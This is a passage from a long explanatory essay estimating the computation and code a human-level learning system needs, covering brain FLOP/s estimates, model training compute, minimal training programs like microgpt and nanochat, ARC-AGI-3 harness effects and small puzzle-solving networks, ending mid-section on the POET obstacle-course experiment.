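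Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method. Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which travel to synapses and make the receiving cells more or less likely to fire. He assumes that a program can ignore whatever happens inside a cell unless it affects the signals the cell sends. The average cell spikes about 0.1 to 1 times a second:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second

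10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough for a simple model in which each arriving spike adds the strength of its synapse to a running total in the receiving cell. Allowing 100 leaves room for complications. Deciding when each cell fires also takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, assuming 10¹¹ cells and 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per cell. The top figure is for a model that tracks the electrical currents through each cell's membrane, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many specialists to consider unnecessary.

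He thinks learning probably fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slower than spikes. Brains also use other signals, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue and electric fields that affect neighbouring cells. These are generally slower, less precise or less common than spikes, so he doubts they add much to the total, although some may be important to how the brain works.

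The range could be too low if the exact timing of spikes matters a lot. One research group trained a deep neural network to imitate a single nerve cell in detail, and simulating every cell this way would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But nerve cells are noisy and many do nearly the same job, so a program might not need to model each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

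### Comparing brains with machines

The second method can be applied to a network that recognises photographs. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle estimate then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that matching a person fully would take 100 times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s.
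2. Suppose that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex.
3. The visual cortex has about 1 to 10% of the brain's nerve cells, so recognition uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain.
4. Dividing 10¹² by those shares gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

He calls the numbers in the first two steps "very made-up", and other reasonable choices give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Networks that predict the retina's output need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to a higher range for the whole brain, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. But a network can use much more arithmetic than a task requires, and Moravec's edge detectors did part of the retina's task with about 10⁹.

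The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased a second

A perfectly efficient computer with the same power supply could therefore do about 10²¹ simple 8-bit operations a second, or about 10¹⁹ if it multiplied numbers the way present chips do. In theory, a computer could exceed these figures by erasing very few bits during long calculations. The brain probably does far less, because nerve fibres use a lot of energy just moving signals from one place to another.

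For the communication method, AI Impacts treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain takes about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Supercomputers can perform some 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second they can take, so a brain with the same ratio would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison and thought the brain's communication was no better than that of one V100, a GPU that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either calculation.

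Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He put the chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than most to low estimates.

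### What drives the high estimates?

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom got much larger numbers in 2008 because they were estimating something else. They wanted to know what it would take to emulate a brain, which means copying its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. AI Impacts lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants at their workshop considered most plausible:

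| Level of emulation | What the program tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Cells, connections and spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical activity within each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolome | The chemicals in each cell as well | 10²⁵ |

Copying a particular person may require the lower rows, but building a machine that can learn like a person doesn't, unless the chemistry does something useful that a simpler program couldn't.

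In 2015 the deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers reached about 10²¹ by a different route. He assumed 200 time steps a second, and gave each cell 10,000 synapses and 250 branches for receiving signals:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ cells × 200 × 10,000 × 250 × 5 × 5 ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s

The two fives, one for the synapses and one for the branches, account for effects that last several time steps. Dettmers considered the result an underestimate because it leaves out some of the processing inside cells.

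The main flaw in Dettmers's estimate is that it multiplies synapses by branches, as if every pair needed a separate calculation. Each synapse is on only one branch, so a program can add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branch totals. That takes about 10,250 operations per cell instead of 2.5 million. The program can also keep running totals, which removes the two factors of five. These changes lower the estimate to about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10¹⁶ if the program skips synapses that have received no recent input. The corrected estimate roughly agrees with the upper part of Carlsmith's range.

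A newer high estimate depends on the assumed firing rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method and 6 × 10¹⁸ by another. The first method multiplies the number of nerve cells by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second, the fastest a cell could fire given its recovery time after each spike. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, the same formula gives only about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

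### Could a gaming computer be enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a human-level system could run at human speed on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He defined "human-level" as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allowed programmers a few years to make the first working version more efficient.

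He starts from Carlsmith's count. He prefers the low figures for synapses and firing rates and allows only one FLOP for each arriving spike, so he gets at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He suggests that programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could reduce this by perhaps another factor of 100 by writing it directly for a chip, although he admits he doesn't justify that number.

Imitations of old video game consoles show how large such a saving can be. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly required a 3-gigahertz PC, but 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s could run imitations that were good enough to play. Perfect accuracy therefore required a clock speed about 120 times higher.

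Memory may be a bigger problem than arithmetic. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read through a hundred times a second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. If Landauer was right that people remember about 10⁹ bits, or an eighth of a gigabyte, the card has more than enough memory. But Cannell, who described the brain as a universal learning machine, expects training to need around 1,000 GPUs because of memory. A card also reaches its full speed only when it multiplies large, densely filled tables of numbers, whereas most brain cells are inactive at any given moment.

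*Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim to training. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. The largest of those models took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so his system would need about 2.5 × 10²¹, or a year on one card. Spread over a twenty-year upbringing, that is 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 250 times less than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵. The claim about training therefore relies on the extra reductions in computation that Byrnes did not justify.

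Yudkowsky's estimate is much lower. He said a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence on a 286, a 1982 computer chip, and that human programmers might manage it on a 1995 home computer after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes could find no written argument for this. He points out that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and he cites a critic who noted that the chip is too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of live video.

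Other forecasters expected a human-level machine to need much more computation than a gaming card provides. In January 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on Metaculus was that a system would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Carmack's guess of thousands of GPUs is a similar amount of computation.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly reused the older figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number but raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (10²⁴ FLOP a year), on the grounds that computers will need more operations than the highly efficient brain to do the same work. It allows for a hundredfold error in either direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ from Sandberg and Bostrom's report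 and a 2021 paper by Levy and Calvert. It uses 10¹⁶ as a convention and says that the question has no canonical answer.

These papers add little evidence about the brain, because they all start from earlier estimates. Narrowing the range would take new measurements, such as recordings of all the signals entering and leaving a nerve cell in a living animal. According to Carlsmith's full report, neuroscientists could not make such recordings in 2020.

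### A lifetime of computation

A computer also has to train the system before anyone can use it. The human equivalent is the computation a brain performs while growing up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years, and stopping at eighteen would give 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the same idea in a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, she considered six ways of using biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. One was to count the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. She didn't expect machines to learn as efficiently as children, so her median for this method was about 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020. She thought better algorithms might bring it down to about 10²⁶ by 2100.

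Companies rarely publish how much computation went into their largest models, so outsiders estimate it. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI's models. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, traces these figures to the *New York Times*. The figure for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI. The last column shows how long a brain would take to do the same amount of computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

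| Model | Year | Training computation (FLOP) | Time for one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 hours |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 months |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 80 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 670 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | about 30,000 years |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. It used as much computation as 500 of these 32-year lifetimes. If the newspaper's estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra's training used as much as nearly a thousand. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

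Epoch AI's totals count only the final training run and leave out a lot of earlier experimental work. For some companies that don't disclose their computation, Epoch AI inferred it from how well the model performs on tests. Those figures can't serve as independent evidence that more computation makes a model better.

### Why do models use more than a lifetime?

An error in the brain estimate could explain part of the excess. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, a lifetime would be only 10²² FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra would have used nearly 100,000 lifetimes' worth. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would have used fewer than ten. The excess would disappear at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range. That is possible, but brains would have to do a thousand times more useful computation than he thought likely.

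Worse algorithms are another plausible cause, because even models trained with similar methods differ in how much they get from their computation. Grok 4 was not markedly better than its smaller rivals GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had found. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5. If better methods can save computation within one family of models, a very different learning rule might save far more.

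Byrnes noticed a related difference between brains and AI systems. Raising a competent twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. By one estimate he cites, the corresponding ratio for AI is several hundred million. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, has suggested that brains are simply undertrained for their size. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that a language model makes the best use of its training when it reads about twenty tokens, or short pieces of text, for each of its weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token. If each of a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counted as a weight, it would need:

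6 × 10¹⁴ weights × 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this would take about 40 million years, and no animal could have a childhood that long. Byrnes doubts that the rule applies to brains, partly because people's skills tend to level off long before they run out of time to practise. Shulman's suggestion could explain why the ratio is low for people, but not how they become so capable with only 10²⁴ FLOP.

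Some of the extra computation goes toward knowledge that no single person has. A large language model can answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, and Byrnes guessed that such models store about a hundred times as much language-related information as an adult brain. But 500 lifetimes of computation isn't comparable to the knowledge of 500 specialists, because each specialist also had to learn to see, walk and hold a conversation, while a model learns grammar only once for all its subjects.

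A model may also learn less from each operation than a child does. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, and her parents choose words she is nearly ready to understand. In its first stage of training, a language model has to predict a fixed collection of text, which contains far more words than any child hears and includes telephone numbers and spelling mistakes that nobody could guess. Children also start with brains that evolution has already shaped, and the computation that took is not part of a child's lifetime total.

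It's hard to say how much each cause contributes, because current models differ from children in all these ways at once. Researchers could test the effect of breadth by training a model only on material about one profession and everyday life, until it reached an adult's standard in both. If it still needed hundreds of lifetimes, broad knowledge could not be the main reason.

Moravec pointed out in 1998 that a company can train a machine once and copy the result, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at 10²⁴ FLOP each, they will together perform around 10³² FLOP while growing up. That is over 100,000 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's training. A learning core could therefore be far less efficient than a child and still be worth running.

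### Fast computers without the right program

Supercomputers passed Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but neither event produced a thinking machine. Moravec had expected a delay, since nobody would use a rare $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. By 2026 that explanation no longer held. An H100, a chip common in data centres, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s in training, so a thousand of them could perform a lifetime's computation in a month, for about $1.4 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Hundreds of companies and universities could afford this, but none has published a program that reaches an adult's general ability with that much computation.

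Besides arithmetic speed, the hardware needs enough memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so his program regenerated them at every time step. Buying more memory would solve that problem, but it wouldn't supply a learning rule that nobody has discovered. Byrnes's greatest doubt about his gaming-card estimate is that researchers may miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with enormous amounts of computation.

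Studying the brain more closely may not reveal the principle quickly. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and change anything in the chip, the methods found interesting patterns in its activity without meaningfully explaining how it processed information.

Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. Even at a million FLOP/s per cell, the top of Carlsmith's range, simulating them all would take 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which any modern phone can manage. But Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of what its nervous system does.

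## What do large language models show about small code?

Nobody has published a short program that learns as well as a child, but programmers have published very short programs that train language models. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and a large one can then answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. The training program, the weights and the training text are files, so anyone who has them can measure how much each contributes.

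### A language model in 200 lines

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released a program that trains a small language model in 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries. In *microgpt*, he describes the file as the full algorithm and adds that "everything else is just efficiency."

The program learns from about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones. *Karpathy's MicroGPT* divides it into six parts:

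1. **Data.** The program loads the names and shuffles them.
2. **Tokenizer.** Each letter gets a number, and one more number stands for a marker at the beginning and end of a name. That makes 27 tokens.
3. **Derivatives.** Every number in the calculation keeps a record of the numbers it came from, so the program can work backwards from the loss and find out how much each weight affected it.
4. **Network.** The network takes the letters so far and gives each of the 27 tokens a probability of coming next.
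5. **Training.** The program takes one name at a time and adjusts the weights by a gradient step. The name "emma" gives it five predictions to learn from, one for each letter and one for the end.
6. **Generation.** The program starts with the marker, picks a letter at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the name and repeats until it picks the marker again.

The network is a tiny transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its main operation is attention, which brings in information from earlier letters. For each letter, the network calculates three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current letter's query with every key so far to get a score for each letter, then turns the scores into shares:

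share of letter i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all letters so far

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The network mixes the letters' values in those proportions and uses the result to predict what comes next.

All 4,192 weights start as random numbers. The loss is about 3.3 at first, which is ln 27, the loss from giving each of the 27 tokens the same probability. After about a minute of training on a laptop, it falls to 2.37. The typical probability of the correct token has then risen from 4% to 9%, which is enough for the model to produce plausible names.

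microgpt goes a long way towards answering the complaint that short programs hide their complexity in libraries. It calculates its own derivatives and uses Python only for basics such as arithmetic, lists and random numbers. By the conversion used for Carmack's estimate, 200 lines come to 64,000 bits, slightly less than the five pages Sutton imagined for a complete core.

Karpathy had released a fuller system, nanochat, in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, says it has around 8,000 lines, including the code for training, conversation and a web chat page. Training a model that can hold a simple conversation takes four hours on eight rented H100 chips and costs about $100. Training for twelve hours produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The four-hour model is weak. It scores 32% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would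 score 25%, and solves fewer than 8% of a set of school maths problems.

The table compares these programs with DeepSeek-R1, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. The comparison assumes 16 bits per weight and about four characters per token of ordinary text.

| System | Training code | Weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 lines, 6 × 10⁴ bits | 4,192, or 7 × 10⁴ bits | 32,000 names, 2 × 10⁶ bits |
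| nanochat, $100 version | 8,300 lines, 3 × 10⁶ bits | 560 million, or 9 × 10⁹ bits | 11 billion tokens, 4 × 10¹¹ bits |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not published | 671 billion, or 10¹³ bits | 15 trillion tokens, 5 × 10¹⁴ bits |

### The case for a small core

nanochat's text is more than 100,000 times as long as its code. The code contains no English grammar and hardly any facts, so what the model knows about either must come from the text. If programmers give the same kind of code a larger network and more text, it learns French, chemistry and programming too. GPT-3 used nearly the same design as GPT-2 with over a hundred times as many weights, and it could translate sentences or do simple sums after seeing a few examples.

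A large model also can't store all of its training text exactly. DeepSeek-R1 has room for about 0.7 bits per token, well below what even good compression would need. Training therefore has to find patterns that many passages share, although models do memorise passages that appear often.

In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued from earlier cases of this kind that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on people's knowledge of a subject. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on many recordings beat the hand-made systems of the 1970s. In vision, networks that learned from photographs replaced hand-written detectors for edges and other features. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like to put what they know into their programs, which helps at first but later limits the programs.

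Sutton's examples show that a program can work without much expert knowledge, but not that design is unnecessary. The networks that did best in vision apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture, which is an assumption about images that people built in. Sutton also chose fields with plenty of data and a clear measure of success.

Sutton doubts that language models are an example of the bitter lesson, although they look like a perfect one. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he said that they learn what a person would say, whereas a learner needs to find out what will happen when it acts. He also thought they lacked a real goal and could not learn from ordinary use. He agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation, but they also depend on knowledge that people have written down, which is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake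 them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

This criticism applies most strongly to a model trained only to predict text. Companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. A model trained this way does learn from the results of its actions, but people have to prepare the tests.

### How much do people add?

Engineers prepare much of what goes into a large model specifically for that model. Under the counting rule used for Carmack's estimate, this material counts as part of the core.

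Engineers choose the text that a language model learns from. OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed web text for GPT-3 and kept 570 gigabytes, using a filter that favoured pages resembling text OpenAI already considered good. nanochat learns from FineWeb-Edu, whose makers had another language model, Llama 3, grade hundreds of thousands of web pages for educational value. They then used the grades to train a filter for the rest. The 8,000 lines of nanochat don't include that larger model, just as Gato's code doesn't include the programs that taught it to play.

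People then teach the model how to respond. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, OpenAI hired about forty contractors to write example answers and to rank the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains at most log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits, so all the rankings contained at most about 600,000 bits. But people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A small amount of human judgement can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal. Some of that judgement arguably belongs to the environment, since children also get examples and corrections from adults.

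Purpose-built tasks are harder to leave out when counting the code needed to train a model. One short program can check a model's answers to a million maths problems against the correct ones. But to train a model for office work, engineers may have to build an imitation website, write a task for it and write a program that checks whether the model completed it. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments over the following year.

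Companies don't publish all this code, so outsiders can't say how many lines it has in total, though it could easily be millions. But the spending on special tasks doesn't prove that a learner needs so many of them. The tasks may make up for a poor learning rule, as extra computation can.

### One model, two scores

The harness can also hide human design, and a test called ARC-AGI-3 shows how much it can affect a score. The test consists of turn-based games on coloured grids, without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. An AI system scores lower the more actions it needs compared with people.

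In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games that it keeps off the internet. The model's best scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the model's memory.

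The two best scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the gap is about 36 points. The weights are the same in both columns, so the gap must come from how the harness handles memory. The model plays worse when the harness discards its reasoning after every move.

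OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI trains its models with these features, so part of the gap may come from testing the model under conditions it wasn't trained for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair.

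Keeping old reasoning and summarising it are general forms of memory, which any complete core would need and which probably take little code, so the gap is not evidence that the adapter contains solutions to the games. The better harness also doesn't explain most of the progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol got that score with the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score on the same harness, 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%.

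Other harnesses contain much more human strategy. In July 2026 a system called Tycho reportedly scored 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* says Tycho's harness lets a model have a separate builder write and test a program that simulates the game before the program is used for planning. People designed that procedure, so it counts as core. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. Those programs count as learned because Astra wrote them itself.

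With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience. It is weaker evidence about the core, because we can't tell from the scores how much practice on similar games went into training. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

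### Can the weights be small too?

Some programs with relatively few weights can solve many of Chollet's older ARC puzzles, which use pairs of coloured grids. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights. TRM scored 44.6% on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, while DeepSeek-R1, with almost 100,000 times as many weights, scored 15.8%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 7.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.3%.

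TRM keeps the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of working numbers z. It uses one small network over and over to improve them:

```
repeat 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x, y, z)    # improve the working numbers
        y = net(y, z)           # improve the answer
```

TRM therefore runs its two-layer network 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 times on a puzzle. It repeats this on up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid turned, and gives the most common answer. This extra computation lets it use fewer weights.

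People do much better than TRM. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Grok 4, a language model from the same period as TRM, also beat it, scoring 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and language models have improved a lot since.

TRM was a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which had 27 million weights and two networks, one fast and one slow. Its makers said that the brain had inspired this design. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes tests that removed or replaced one part at a time:

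- An ordinary transformer of the same size, in place of the two networks, scored within about five percentage points of HRM.
- Letting the model revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and using eight rounds instead of one doubled it.
- Training only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, without the other 560 puzzles, still gave 31%, compared with 41% for the full training.

In the last test, HRM never saw the answers it had to produce, so the result was legitimate. But most of its ability came from learning each test puzzle's rule separately, by adjusting its weights on many altered copies of the puzzle's examples. Each altered puzzle has its own label, and HRM can't process a label it didn't see in training. It scored 32% on hidden puzzles after training on their examples too.

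TRM also uses labels, and each label has 512 learned numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 versions of each, that could be about 490 million numbers, so the usual figure of 7 million weights must leave them out. These numbers come from training and add nothing to the code, but they make TRM's memory much larger than that figure suggests.

The code has become simpler over time, and the results have improved. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) replaced y and z with a single set of numbers, some of which change quickly and others slowly. This version beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. Not every simplification helps, though. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged y and z without the slow numbers, accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 71.9%.

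TRM's design also has to change with the task. The design that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes in another test, while the one that solved 85.3% of the mazes did worse on Sudoku. These programs show that a few million weights and short code can be enough to solve difficult puzzles of a known type. A general learner would have to work without a person choosing its design and making altered copies of its training examples.

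CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, needs even less outside help, with no earlier training or outside data. It trains a new network on each puzzle to find a short description of that puzzle, much as Solomonoff's method would, but using gradient descent instead of searching through all programs. ARC Prize reports a score of about 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1.

### A child's hundred million words

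Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a thirteen-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. Even the model that nanochat trains in four hours, which can barely hold a coherent conversation, was trained on about 8 billion words, roughly 80 times as many as the child has heard.

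The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The organisers supply training text that includes transcribed speech to children, film subtitles and children's books. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

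In the first round, the winning models beat some models trained on trillions of words. This suggests that learning grammar doesn't require a huge amount of text, which agrees with Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that English syntax contains very little information. But the tests covered grammar and basic understanding, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can talk or reason like a thirteen-year-old. Some entrants also trained their models on the same text hundreds of times. In the second round, in 2024, models that used more computation generally did better, and none of the entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own example models.

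For the third round, in 2025, the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text and added a category in which a small model could learn from a larger one's feedback. New training objectives and network designs again did best. Better learning rules can therefore replace some data, but nobody has yet produced a model with a teenager's general ability by training it on only as many words as a teenager has heard or read.

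A child also sees, touches and moves, and the raw signal from the eyes is far larger than any collection of text. Sight can't be the whole explanation, though, because children who are blind from birth learn to speak about as well as others. They can still handle objects and get responses from their parents, which a language model can't do while it trains on text.

Another explanation is that evolution has already trained the child. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that training on internet text is a kind of "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model the kind of starting point that animals have at birth. On this view, it is unfair to compare a newborn with a network of random weights. A child's learning is closer to that of a trained model that learns a new game from its own notes.

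The size of the genome limits how far this argument can go. The functional part of human DNA holds about 5 × 10⁸ bits, and DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 20,000 times as much. Evolution can't have given children anything like a trained model's store of facts, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there were no words to learn from. But evolution could have given them a much better learning rule, useful drives and a good initial structure. If so, a small core that learns from 100 million words exists, but it is different from nanochat's.

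The comparison also affects what to count as the learning program. microgpt's method is short, but it learns very slowly at first. At full scale, it produces a model that can pick up a new task quickly, and that ability is stored in trillions of bits of weights. Karpathy thinks most of those bits hold facts that a good thinker could look up, and guesses that a "cognitive core" might need only about a billion weights. That would still be 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, over a thousand times Carmack's estimate. Getting down to that estimate would require a short program that produces the same ability without first training on internet text.

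### Learning on the job

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can learn during a task only by keeping information in its context, the text it can refer to while it works. A new employee, by contrast, improves over months and keeps most of what she learns.

ARC-AGI-3 shows that this can work very well for a single game. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects, rules and unfinished plans, and carried it forward in its notes. But this learning is fragile, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by almost two-thirds when the harness discarded the model's reasoning and oldest messages. Neither result shows that a model would keep improving at a job for six months.

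Patel has compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. Notes work well for the rules of a grid game, but some skills can't be taught through notes alone, because the next student would know what had gone wrong without having practiced.

HRM and TRM do change their weights for new puzzles, so their learning lasts, but they learn very slowly. TRM's training for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100 chips, whereas a person usually needs only a few examples to find each rule. A worker needs to learn quickly from a few examples and also keep the skill without damaging older ones. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reports matching TRM's score much faster, with a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming card. His program still learns a fixed set of puzzles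 all together, so it doesn't have to handle new ones arriving one at a time.

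## What have simple learners achieved when given rich experience?

Language models and puzzle programs learn from collections of examples that people have assembled. If the minimal-code claim is right, a simple learner should also be able to develop many abilities in a world where there is always something new to learn. Researchers have tested this by keeping the learning rule the same and changing the world.

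### Obstacle courses that get harder

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, described a program that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated walkers to cross them. Each walker has two legs, a neural network of about 2,800 weights and a course of its own. The first course is flat. The program then repeats four steps:

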